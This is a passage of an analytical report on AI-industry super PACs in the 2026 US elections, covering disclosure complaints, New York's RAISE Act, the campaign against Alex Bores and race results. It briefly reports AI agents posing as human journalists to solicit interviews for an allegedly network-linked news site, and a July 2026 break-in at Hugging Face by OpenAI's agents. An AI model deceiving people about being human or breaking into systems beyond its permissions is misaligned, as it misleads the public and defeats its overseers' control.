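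The FEC has acted against similar arrangements before. In the 1990s, Louisiana Senate candidate Woody Jenkins paid for telephone services through his advertising company because the real supplier had ties to the white supremacist David Duke. The FEC treated the advertising company as only a channel for the payment. But in 2022 three commissioners voted to dismiss a complaint about payments by a pro-Trump committee, taking a narrow view of when committees must list subcontractors. The Campaign Legal Center considers that view wrong and has challenged the dismissal in court. Because the law is unsettled, even a fully staffed FEC might not rule against the two committees.

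The concealment could hide illegal coordination with a candidate. If one media buyer works for both a candidate and the super PAC supporting her, it could use what it learns about her plans to place the super PAC's advertisements where her campaign is short of money. Reporters can look for such overlaps if both organizations name the buyer in their filings, but not if the super PAC names only Lantern. The Campaign Legal Center offered no evidence that anyone in the network had coordinated with a campaign.

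The payments continued after the complaint. By late October the network had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Sledge's analysis of FEC records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

The two committees do not appear to have answered the complaint in public, and the FEC has announced no decision. The FEC keeps such cases confidential until it closes them, so the committees may have answered privately. The agency was also unable to act for much of 2026. It needs four commissioners to open an investigation, and NOTUS reported in May, in an article about a different complaint, that it had had fewer than four for more than a year and had a backlog of hundreds of cases. A ruling could therefore come years after the election.

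### Build American AI

Build American AI, which Nathan Leamer runs, is the network's 501(c)(4) group. It pays for campaigns about AI policy instead of openly supporting candidates. Its budget and donors are unknown.

The lead committee can have paid for very little of Build American AI's work. It spent $11.04 million in 2025, of which $10 million went to the two affiliates and $539,408 to running costs, so it could have given the nonprofit at most $500,000 that year. Its cash balances leave room for only a few hundred thousand dollars more in the first half of 2026. Build American AI planned to spend millions, so it must have received most of its money directly from donors.

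Andreessen Horowitz or its founders could be among those donors, but no public record shows whether they are. If they are, the published total of about $115 million in political giving for the cycle does not include those gifts.

The other side of the AI fight relies on undisclosed money at least as much. Public First Action, the nonprofit that works for stricter rules, has raised $80 million, according to Scripps News, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic announced its gifts and, as Sledge notes, barred the group from spending them on elections. Most of the other half came from anonymous donors. Leading the Future's funding is easier to examine because most of its known money went to a super PAC.

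Build American AI's methods have drawn more criticism than its funding, and the evidence for the three main accusations is of uneven quality.

In May 2026 Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that Build American AI was paying influencers to promote the American AI industry and to present Chinese AI as a threat. The campaign began with "lifestyle influencers", who usually post about subjects such as fashion or family life, and avoided technical questions about the quality or safety of AI.

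This is the best documented of the three accusations. Paid political promotion is common, and viewers are used to advertisements from unfamiliar groups, but the objection is that they may mistake an influencer's post for a personal opinion when a group that hides its donors paid for it. Leamer had told Politico in January that messages would work better if they stressed how AI could revive American manufacturing or help consumers. He was describing his general approach, not responding to WIRED, but his remarks suggest that the choice of message was deliberate.

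In June the watchdog group The Midas Project reported that a series of fake social media accounts were connected to Build American AI. One of them, "@JonathanDoomer", posed as a real critic of AI. It posted praise of China, attacks on innovation and memes that encouraged violence to stop AI. Politico later described the account as a "strawman" for the arguments Leading the Future thought its opponents were making.

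Build American AI replied that the accounts were not a "core part" of its strategy. This is a weak answer, because the group disputed only the accounts' importance and did not deny a connection to them. The Midas Project campaigns against the companies concerned, so its claims need careful checking, but Build American AI's reply makes the basic connection easier to believe. The reports do not establish who approved the posts about violence, or whether anyone mistook them for the views of real safety advocates.

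The tactic seems worse than paying influencers, who at least promote the sponsor's own position. A false critic attributes views to opponents that they didn't express, which in this case could have made supporters of safety laws look dangerous.

In April, an investigation by Model Republic linked Leading the Future to The Wire by Acutus, a news site that appeared to run largely on AI. The site allegedly used AI agents that posed as human journalists to ask people for interviews. It had published nearly 100 articles, some with real quotes from people who may have thought they were writing to a reporter. Many of the articles closely matched the super PAC's views on regulation, and the site targeted researchers and advocates who wanted AI development to slow down.

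The site's link to the network is less certain than its behavior. Similar opinions cannot show who owned or paid for the site, since many people in the industry share the network's views. A payment record or an admission would be much stronger evidence. Leading the Future does not appear to have publicly acknowledged any connection.

### The firm's responsibility for these campaigns

Andreessen Horowitz's ties to Build American AI are mainly indirect, through money and people. The firm's founders are the largest donors to the super PAC that leads the network, and its head of government affairs took part in the talks before the launch. The two organizations also want the same national standard and warn about Chinese AI.

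None of the published reports shows that the firm ordered, approved or knew in advance about the influencers, the false accounts or the news site. The dates also help the firm somewhat, because Andreessen and Horowitz made their second gift on February 11, before any of the three reports appeared, and the network's filings show no later gift from them.

Still, the founders chose to fund an organization whose style of campaigning was already known. Vlasto came from Fairshake, which had run a misleading attack on a candidate. Transformer noted at the launch that Moffatt had worked on misleading advertising campaigns for Meta in its battle with TikTok. Donors this large could ask what the network's nonprofit does, or publicly object to it. Neither founder appears to have done so, whereas Brockman, who gave half as much, at least stopped donating.

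## New York's RAISE Act and the campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future spent more to stop Alex Bores than on any other candidate in the 2026 elections. Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, had sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, the second major state law on frontier AI safety after California's. He then ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future's affiliate Think Big spent $8.2 million against him. In June 2026 he lost the Democratic primary by about four points to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

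### The bill that passed in June 2025

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, shortly before the US Senate dropped the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The bill resembled SB 1047, which California's Governor Newsom had vetoed the previous September. It imposed duties on "large developers", meaning companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on computing power for such models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025).

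The bill defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing power to train. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output, if that cost more than $5 million. The distillation clause would have caught few startups. A startup that spent $6 million distilling somebody else's model would have produced a frontier model, but it would not have counted as a large developer because its total spending was far below $100 million. The clause mattered more for a big laboratory that wanted to release a small, cheap copy of its best model without testing it.

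A large developer could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting with no meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Before release the developer had to write a safety plan, publish it with redactions, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It also had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

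Bores consulted OpenAI, Anthropic and other large AI companies while drafting the bill, and he removed a requirement for outside safety audits because, he said, the industry refused to accept them, according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*.

### What changed before it became law

A New York governor can bargain over a bill after the legislature has passed it. The governor signs the original text, and in return legislative leaders introduce a second bill with the changes the governor wants. No rule obliges the legislature to pass the second bill, but it has never broken such a deal, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul has changed about one in seven bills this way, more than any of her predecessors. An industry that has lost in the legislature can therefore still try to get a bill changed by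 persuading one person, the governor.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, eight days after President Trump's order against state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her objection, in a memorandum, that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The second bill followed in January, and she signed it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That bill replaced the original article with a new one, much of it copied from California's SB 53.

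The table compares the RAISE Act's June 2025 text with the final text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The amounts of the original fines are from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the full duties | Over $100 million spent on computing power for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue the year before |
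| A model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No release | No direct ban |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish it | Write, follow and publish it, and explain major changes within 30 days |
| Tests | Keep records that let others repeat them | Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life or of serious injury |
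| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | 90 days after signing | January 1, 2027 |

The loss of the release ban matters most. Under the final text, a large developer must explain how it weighs risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model. The state can fine a developer for breaking its plan, but the developer writes that plan itself.

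The final text also covers fewer incidents. The June bill counted a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as an incident if that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might well have qualified under that definition, but it is much less likely to qualify under the final text, which uses California's narrower one.

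New York's law is still stricter than California's in several respects. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. The New York law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, and lets the department write detailed rules. Large developers must pay for the office and send it a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

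They must also file a statement about themselves and renew it every two years. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the previous five years. The state would therefore learn of any venture capital firm with a stake that large in an AI laboratory.

The law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". This addresses part of Andreessen Horowitz's constitutional objection to state AI laws, since the law doesn't cover models with no connection to New York. But an open model could be "operating" in New York as soon as somebody there runs it.

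As of early December 2026, the law had not yet taken effect. Davis Wright Tremaine thought the New York and California laws could be "prime targets" for the federal task force that challenges state AI laws.

### The lobbying and its effect

The bill's sponsors, Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, said in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that "tech lobbyists and venture capitalists" had spent millions trying to kill or weaken it. They were politicians announcing a victory, and the figure is hard to check because they named no firm and gave no breakdown.

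The order of events suggests that lobbying worked. Hochul proposed scaling back the bill after the industry lobbied against it, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025). Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology industry, thanked her on the day she signed it. Tech:NYC (2025) called the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy".

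None of this shows how much Andreessen Horowitz itself achieved. The final text has one feature the firm's policy staff had argued for, a threshold based on revenue instead of spending on computing power. But California had already adopted that threshold, and Hochul had good reason to copy a law that the same companies were preparing to follow. The firm failed in its main goal, which was to keep states from regulating model development.

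The changes included a real gain for Little Tech. A startup with high training costs and little revenue would have carried the full duties under the June text. Under the final text, as under SB 53, it has only the basic duties, and the attorney general cannot fine it under the law. The 90 percent cut in the fines, however, helps only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, because nobody else can be fined.

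The agreement also weakened the firm's complaint about a patchwork of state laws. After March 2026, California and New York, the two states with frontier safety laws, used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, the same revenue test and nearly the same list of disclosures. A company that complies in California has to do little more in New York than report faster, submit a filing and pay a fee.

### Why the network chose Bores

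Leading the Future named Bores as its first target on November 17, 2025, while the bill was still waiting for Hochul's decision. Its leaders, Moffatt and Vlasto, accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's edge in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). That was strong language for a bill whose requirements were much the same as the major AI developers' own policies. The legislature noted in the final law that these developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily.

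The seat was a sensible choice for a group that wanted to make a point. Jerry Nadler was retiring after more than thirty years in the House, and the district is so Democratic that the primary winner would almost certainly go to Congress and could expect to stay there. In Congress, Bores could have helped write the federal standard that the network wanted. He lacked the advantages of an incumbent, and the news media would follow a Manhattan race closely.

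Bores also understood the industry, having worked for Palantir, which network donor Joe Lonsdale co-founded. Common Dreams reported his reply that if the network's backers feared regulation by someone who knew their industry, that fear was revealing.

Bores (2026) writes in The Nation that the network first promised to spend "millions" against him and three weeks later raised that to at least $10 million. Fairshake had spent about as much against Katie Porter in 2024. Publishing a budget half a year before the vote mainly serves to warn other legislators, as does announcing reserves, which Fairshake did.

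The timing may also have been meant as a warning to Hochul, who was up for re-election in 2026 in one of the four states where the network had said it would start. If so, she still signed the bill, and she had already shown with other bills that she would demand changes without pressure from a super PAC.

### The campaign

In an interview before the advertisements against him appeared, Bores predicted that they would have little to do with his AI policy, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). His prediction was consistent with the network's stated plan to campaign on other issues.

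The campaign against Bores had other reasons to avoid the subject of AI regulation. Lasher, the other leading candidate, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), so an attack on the law would have applied to both of them. Only registered Democrats could vote in the primary, and a promise of lighter rules for AI companies was unlikely to win many of them over.

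Think Big paid for the attacks, which made up 44 percent of the committee's spending in the cycle and 22 percent of the whole network's advertising, according to Citation Needed's figures. The attacks also account for nearly all the money the network spent opposing anyone. If Think Big spent its donors' money in proportion to their gifts, Andreessen and Horowitz paid for about $5.4 million of the campaign against Bores.

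The attacks gave Bores an issue that set him apart in a field of eight candidates. On the day of the network's announcement, The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that wants stricter rules for technology companies, predicted that the attacks would strengthen his reputation as a champion of AI safety. The group was an ally of Bores, but much of the national press did later cover him as the AI industry's chief target. A week before the vote, Bores wrote in The Nation that the race would show other politicians "whether AI can be checked at all".

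The attention also brought him outside support that he could not control, most of it from groups in the rival AI network.

### Public First and Anthropic's money

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to counter Leading the Future. Public First wants more government oversight of AI and supports candidates of both parties who agree. Its structure is similar to Leading the Future's. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) with ties to three super PACs, according to Axios. One of them, Jobs and Democracy PAC, supported Bores.

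Half of Public First Action's $80 million came from Anthropic, as Scripps News reported.

Published figures for the network's spending on Bores vary widely. Jobs and Democracy alone spent nearly $7 million, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Voters go to the polls across New York to decide key races* (2026). West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* gives about $11 million for Public First Action, and another press estimate is about $15 million. The highest figure, almost $19 million, comes from subtracting Think Big's $8.2 million from the total in *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026). The counts probably include different groups and stop at different dates, but all except the lowest, which covers a single committee, exceed the amount spent against him.

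Critics could object that Bores was no freer of AI money than his opponents, since Anthropic had funded much of the organization that helped him. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome because it already publishes the kind of safety policies the RAISE Act requires. It would have to change little under the law, while a competitor that had done less would have to catch up. A donor can support a rule out of both conviction and self-interest, and Andreessen Horowitz can oppose one for the same reasons.

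The charge of regulatory capture is weaker. A law that protected Anthropic from competitors would have to burden smaller companies more than it burdened Anthropic. The RAISE Act puts its heaviest duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue, including Anthropic.

How the money reached the race also complicates the objection. If Public First Action respected Anthropic's ban on using its gifts for elections, the money for Bores came from the group's other, mostly anonymous donors. Anthropic's gifts could still have helped indirectly by covering costs that those donors would otherwise have paid. Either way, voters could less easily find out who had paid for a pro-Bores advertisement than who had paid for one from Think Big, whose money came almost entirely from a super PAC with a short public list of donors.

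Going by Leading the Future's disclosed donors, Anthropic's opponent in the race was Andreessen Horowitz more than OpenAI. Much of the press nonetheless described the race as a fight between Anthropic and OpenAI, and City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) listed OpenAI among the night's winners.

### The result

The primary took place on June 23, 2026. With 85 percent of the vote counted, Lasher led Bores 39 percent to 35 percent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). The remaining 26 percent went to the other candidates. The best known were Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and George Conway, a lawyer and critic of Trump.

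Nadler had chosen Lasher as his successor, Hochul was Lasher's former boss, and most of the Democratic establishment supported him. Many unions backed Bores, as West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is “the Fight of Our Time”* (2026) describes. The contest was also partly between neighborhoods, because Lasher represented the West Side in the Assembly and Bores the East Side. City & State listed the West Side and former mayor Michael Bloomberg among the winners, ahead of OpenAI.

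Bores partly blamed the AI industry for his loss. In his concession speech, he said that some of the world's most powerful people had "decided they wanted to make me an example", according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. In July, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Axios that the group had the resources to keep building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". Lasher hardly fits that description, though the candidates the group had supported elsewhere may.

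### Whether the spending decided the race

The margin was small enough for advertising to have affected the result. Bores and Lasher would have tied if about two in every hundred voters had switched from Lasher to Bores. Think Big spent its $8.2 million on a primary in one compact district where only registered Democrats could vote, and it seems quite possible that this spending lowered Bores's share by two points.

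But the groups supporting Bores spent more than those opposing him. The claim that AI money beat him therefore assumes that attacks were more effective per dollar than support. That can happen, especially when viewers learn something damaging about a candidate they barely know, but the spending totals alone are not evidence that it happened here.

Bores also gained support after the network attacked him, finishing with 35 percent of the vote. He had been polling in the single digits before it got involved, according to an account in Axios the day after the primary. Early polls in a crowded race mostly reflect name recognition, and Schlossberg was far better known. Several candidates dropped out before the vote, and unions would probably have helped Bores in any case. The attacks therefore don't explain the whole rise, but they gave him national publicity and gave Public First its reason to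 spend heavily on a state legislator.

Leading the Future probably helped make Bores a serious contender, and then may have helped keep him from winning. Without the network, Lasher might still have won, and Bores might have finished further behind.

The network's spending gained it very little on policy. The sponsor of the RAISE Act lost to a co-sponsor who also wanted to halt data center construction. Axios concluded that the race was not "a simple tale of AI super PAC money yielding results", and doubted that it would scare future candidates away from AI safety.

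If the network aimed to deter other legislators, it could still count the race a success. A legislator considering a similar bill can see that Bores sponsored one and lost, and may not ask why, but can also see that he became nationally known within months and attracted more than $10 million in outside support. The network also spent almost nothing against anyone else, although in October it had $34 million left, enough for about four more campaigns on this scale. Fairshake, by contrast, had kept its threat credible by attacking several well-known opponents.

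Lasher won the seat easily in November. He takes office in January 2027, the month the RAISE Act takes effect, and may soon have to vote on whether Congress should preempt it.

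## The 2026 congressional races: where the network spent and what it won

Leading the Future spent heavily to defeat only one candidate, Alex Bores, and put the rest of its advertising money into supporting candidates. By late November the network had reported $37.3 million in independent expenditures across 50 races, according to Citation Needed. Of that, $18.8 million supported Republicans, $10.3 million supported Democrats and $8.2 million opposed Bores. Most of the candidates it supported won, but many were running in safe seats. Its biggest gamble of the general election, on a Republican senator in South Carolina, failed.

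### How the network chose candidates

The network looked for contested primaries in districts that one party seemed sure to win in November. In April it promised $1.5 million to Jim Kingston in Georgia, Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa. All three were running in reliably Republican districts and faced primary opponents, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Spending probably achieves the most in such primaries because few people vote, the candidates are often unknown, and the winner can expect to hold the seat for years.

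The network often chose Republicans whom Donald Trump had endorsed, including Flint, McGowan and the three Senate candidates it announced in May: Julia Letlow in Louisiana, Kurt Alme in Montana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma. Letlow and Hern were already the frontrunners, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. The network also supported incumbents with a record on AI, such as Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act. The Democrats it supported included incumbents Ritchie Torres of New York and Jimmy Panetta of California.

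It is hard to tell how much a candidate's views on AI mattered. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center thought the main test was whether a politician would build data centers or deregulate AI, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. But Bloomberg found, in a post-election report that NDTV Profit carried, that many of the candidates had little record on AI.

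In Oklahoma's Senate race, American Mission, the network's Republican affiliate, spent $221,000 supporting Hern. The Republican affiliate of Public First, the rival network that wants stricter rules, spent $808,000 on him, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a critical tracker of campaign filings that also reports the American Mission figure. Since the two groups have opposite aims, each probably wanted to be on good terms with a man about to become a senator, rather than both choosing him for his position on AI law.

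### Advertisements about other subjects

The network had planned from the start to campaign on issues such as immigration and the economy. In Texas, American Mission ran an ad presenting Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for the House, as a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the ad came closest to discussing AI when it mentioned his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China".

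Public First's affiliates advertised in much the same way. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes one of their ads, which used Trump's praise to promote Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. The newspaper found the texts from both networks so generic that an AI might have written them.

The tactic makes sense for the same reason it did for Fairshake, since few primary voters choose a nominee based on who should regulate AI developers. An advertisement about AI would also have reminded people of an industry that many disliked. The network said it also wanted its candidates "defined early", which for an unknown candidate means telling voters who he is before an opponent does.

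The drawback is that a candidate who wins this way has made voters no promise about AI and can change position later with little political risk.

### The spring primaries

Two Democratic primaries in Illinois come close to a controlled comparison. Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean, both former members of Congress, sought to return to the House from different districts. On February 13, Think Big, the network's Democratic affiliate, reported two payments of $555,568 for each candidate, according to Transformer. It later spent about $320,000 more on digital advertising and text messages for Jackson, bringing his total to $1.4 million, compared with $1.1 million for Bean.

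Jackson lost in March and Bean won, against opponents Fox News described as several candidates from the far left. Jackson had served a prison sentence for spending campaign funds on himself, which may explain more of the difference than anything Think Big did. The rival network, Public First, apparently didn't attack him. Its Democratic affiliate had reported $1 million in spending against him but then amended every item to zero.

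The Associated Press wrote, in a story that Fortune carried, that the AI and crypto industries had "spent big and lost often" in Illinois. A few weeks later, Leading the Future claimed Illinois as a success. One of the two races supported the AP's account, and the other supported Leading the Future's.

American Mission had spent about $748,000 on Gober in Texas by early March. The media tracking firm AdImpact counted only $372,000 for airing the advertisement described above, so the rest presumably paid for other advertising, mail or production. Gober won the nomination, and The Texas Tribune credited the advertising with helping him.

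Flint's primary in Montana was less close. American Mission spent $877,000 on advertisements for him, and he beat Al Olszewski by 30 points. Olszewski told the Los Angeles Times that a grassroots candidate could not compete with that kind of money. He may be right that he never had a chance, but Trump had endorsed Flint, and a Trump endorsement can produce that margin without help from a super PAC.

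### The retreat before November

Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to a TechCrunch count cited in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. By October 26 it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, Bot Mutiny reported, although it had $34 million in cash. Late spending raised the general election total to about $10 million, most of it in safe seats, according to WIRED reporting cited in Stan's *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (2026).

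Sledge compared the filings of both AI networks with independent race ratings in late October. Only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to the contested general election races that would decide control of Congress.

The network's explanation, according to TechCrunch, was that money works better in primaries, where it can build a candidate's name recognition and influence the candidate's approach to AI policy. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen gave Sledge another explanation, that the companies had underestimated how much the public "despises the data center buildout" and the prospect of losing jobs to AI.

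The first explanation is sound but incomplete, because it doesn't account for the reserve. A group that meant to win in primaries had no need to hold $31.5 million after most of them were over. Claypool's explanation is also incomplete. Public First argued for stricter rules, which most voters wanted, yet it also withdrew from most general elections, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

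Both networks had another reason to stay out. A group that wants friends in both parties can support a Republican in a safe Republican seat without offending Democrats much, but not in a seat that might decide the majority.

### Losses in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina

The network made an exception for Republican Senate candidates. On September 16 it announced $2 million for Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina and South Dakota, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. All four states normally vote Republican, and Trump won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024.

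By October, Republican senator Darline Graham was at risk of losing her seat. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". The network responded with more advertising, much of it through Building the Future, a new committee for candidates who support data centers. Graham lost with 46.5 percent of the vote.

Published figures for the network's spending on her run from $2 million to $5.2 million, mainly because they cover different committees and dates.

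| Published figure | What it seems to cover |
|---|---|
| Over $2 million | American Mission only |
| Over $4.1 million | The whole network, in Bloomberg's count just after the election |
| $4.8 million | American Mission and Building the Future, in several reports just after the election |
| $5.2 million | The same two committees, in Citation Needed's count from late November |

Building the Future spent $2.51 million, which leaves about $2.3 million of the $4.8 million for American Mission, consistent with the lowest figure. The $400,000 gap between $4.8 million and $5.2 million may be spending that the committees reported late. It may also include the $374,286 that American Mission had earlier spent on a different candidate in the same race, Lindsey Graham, which an earlier Citation Needed page listed separately. Adding that to $4.8 million gives about $5.17 million.

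Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina, and Flint also lost in November, but the network's spending on them came before their primaries. American Mission reported $509,067 for Buckhout in February and had spent the $877,000 on Flint by the end of May. Stan gives a lower figure for Flint, $590,428, which matches the tracker's running total before the last purchases in May.

Both candidates won the nominations the network had spent money to help them win. The post-election reports give no higher figures for either candidate, so the network apparently did little to defend them in the autumn. Guardrails Alliance, which formed in June to counter the industry's super PACs and had its own money, also opposed Flint.

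### Counting the wins

Forty-one of the 48 candidates the network supported won seats, according to Bloomberg's early count. Two races were still undecided, including Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi, so the final total would be between 41 and 43, a success rate of 85 to 90 percent.

That leaves five losses, including Jackson, Graham, Flint and Buckhout. Bloomberg did not list all the losers, but the fifth could be Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who lost in November after the network said in April that it would support him.

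The picture changes with the method.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Every candidate the network supported | 41 of 48 won, with two races open |
| Graham, Flint and Buckhout, the general election losses that most reports stressed | None of three won |
| Those three and Jared Moskowitz | One of four won |
| Advertising money, including the attacks on Bores | At least 21 percent failed |

Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, kept his seat in what Miller and colleagues called a "hotly contested" race. The network had spent over $300,000 on him during the primaries. It won one competitive general election if his race is included and none otherwise. The last row totals the spending on Jackson, Graham, Flint and Buckhout, about $8 million out of $37.3 million.

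White argues that the AI and crypto super PACs won every safe race but put most of their money in competitive races behind candidates who lost. Her method depends on when races are rated as competitive. Citation Needed's *Elections* uses the Cook Political Report's ratings from October 20 and 23 and does not update them, so a seat that became competitive in the last ten days would still appear as safe. A group that chose the seat in April had even less information about how competitive it would be.

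None of these methods measures what the network changed, which would require knowing who would have won without it. The 85 percent figure is almost useless for this, because the network could have reached it by picking incumbents. But general election results alone are also a poor test of a group that spent nearly three quarters of its advertising money on primaries. A few hundred thousand dollars could most easily have made a difference in a contested primary for a safe seat, and Bean's and Gober's primaries are the more plausible examples.

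### Why total spending is $37 million or $54 million

Citation Needed counts only independent expenditures that the committees reported to the FEC. Bloomberg gave a higher figure for the network's total spending, "at least $54 million," without a breakdown. That is close to the amount the federal committees must have paid out, about $55 million, since they raised $75.85 million from donors and had just over $20 million left after the election.

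The gap of roughly $17 million would then be everything other than federal campaign advertising, including staff, polling, consultants and the $3 million that the lead committee sent to its Florida committee for Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor. Bloomberg may have counted differently, for example by including Build American AI, the network's nonprofit. That group promoted 16 Republican state legislators in eight states through issue advertising that does not appear in federal filings. The committees' post-election reports, due on December 3, should account for more of the difference.

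Other totals are lower because they are older. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, had counted $23.5 million by June, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). White's tracker also gives a total of $79 million for all AI super PACs, not just this network.

### The Democratic wave, data centers and exit polls

Republicans had bigger problems in 2026 than their ties to the AI industry. Trump and Vice President JD Vance both acknowledged that the war with Iran had contributed to the party's defeat, and Vance also mentioned the cost of living, according to The New Arab's *Pro-Palestine groups celebrate historic US election victories*. In *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, Republican technology consultant Evan Swarztrauber ranked the war and its effects at home among voters' top concerns and said the party's association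 with "runaway AI" was "certainly not helping".

The results for Public First's Republicans support his ranking. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans with support from either AI network lost. If voters had mainly been punishing politicians for siding with the industry, the Republicans the pro-regulation network supported should have done noticeably better.

Many voters were still angry about data centers. By Stan's count, voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and Bloomberg counted 43 cities that voted for restrictions. Several Democrats who won governorships, including Amy Acton in Ohio and Jocelyn Benson in Michigan, had supported some form of moratorium on building them. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concluded that this opposition helped shape important races.

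The ballot measures isolate the issue better than any race between candidates, but they do not represent the country, because towns usually hold such votes where opposition is already organized. According to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, twenty-one of the successful measures were in Ohio, and they ranged from outright bans to rules on zoning and approval.

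Exit polls offer a broader sample. Two thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good. In exit polling that the Daily Caller News Foundation cites, 56 percent called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. The second figure probably overstates how many votes AI decided, because a voter can call the war, prices, health care and AI all major factors.

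These polls are bad for the network's reputation, but they don't directly test its main demand. A voter who fears a higher electricity bill from a nearby data center may have no opinion on whether Congress should preempt California's SB 53. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the network's favorite argument, "beat China," had not resonated where the party needed it to.

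### What research finds about campaign money

Political scientists have good evidence that campaigns change fewer minds in general elections than their budgets suggest. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) and found that the average effect on voters' choice of candidate was zero. In such experiments, researchers typically choose at random which voters a campaign contacts, then compare how those voters and those not chosen intend to vote.

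The reason is probably party loyalty. By November most voters know each candidate's party and vote accordingly. In a primary all the candidates belong to the same party, so voters can't use this cue, and Kalla and Broockman did find signs of persuasion there. On this evidence, the network was right to spend most of its money before the summer, and the $5.2 million for Graham was the kind of spending least likely to work.

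Most of those experiments tested canvassing, telephone calls and mail, so they are weaker evidence about television. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), by John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw, examined elections from 2000 to 2018 and found that television advertising moves votes, and many more in lower-level races than in presidential ones. An estimate of zero effect is therefore too pessimistic for a race like Graham's, though neither study suggests that late advertising could offset a national swing of this size.

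Money can also buy attention from politicians, whether or not it sways voters. In an earlier experiment, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with its local members. Everyone who would attend had donated to campaigns, but the group disclosed this in its requests to only some offices, chosen at random. Those offices made senior officials available three to four times as often as the others.

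That result fits the way the network spread its money over dozens of likely winners. But the donors in the experiment were local people, not a national super PAC that by law cannot give to candidates, and the result concerned meetings rather than votes. Panetta, whom the network supported with nearly $600,000, spoke after the election of preserving "American innovation and competitiveness" in federal law. He may well have held that view before Think Big bought its first advertisement for him.

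### Public First and Guardrails Alliance

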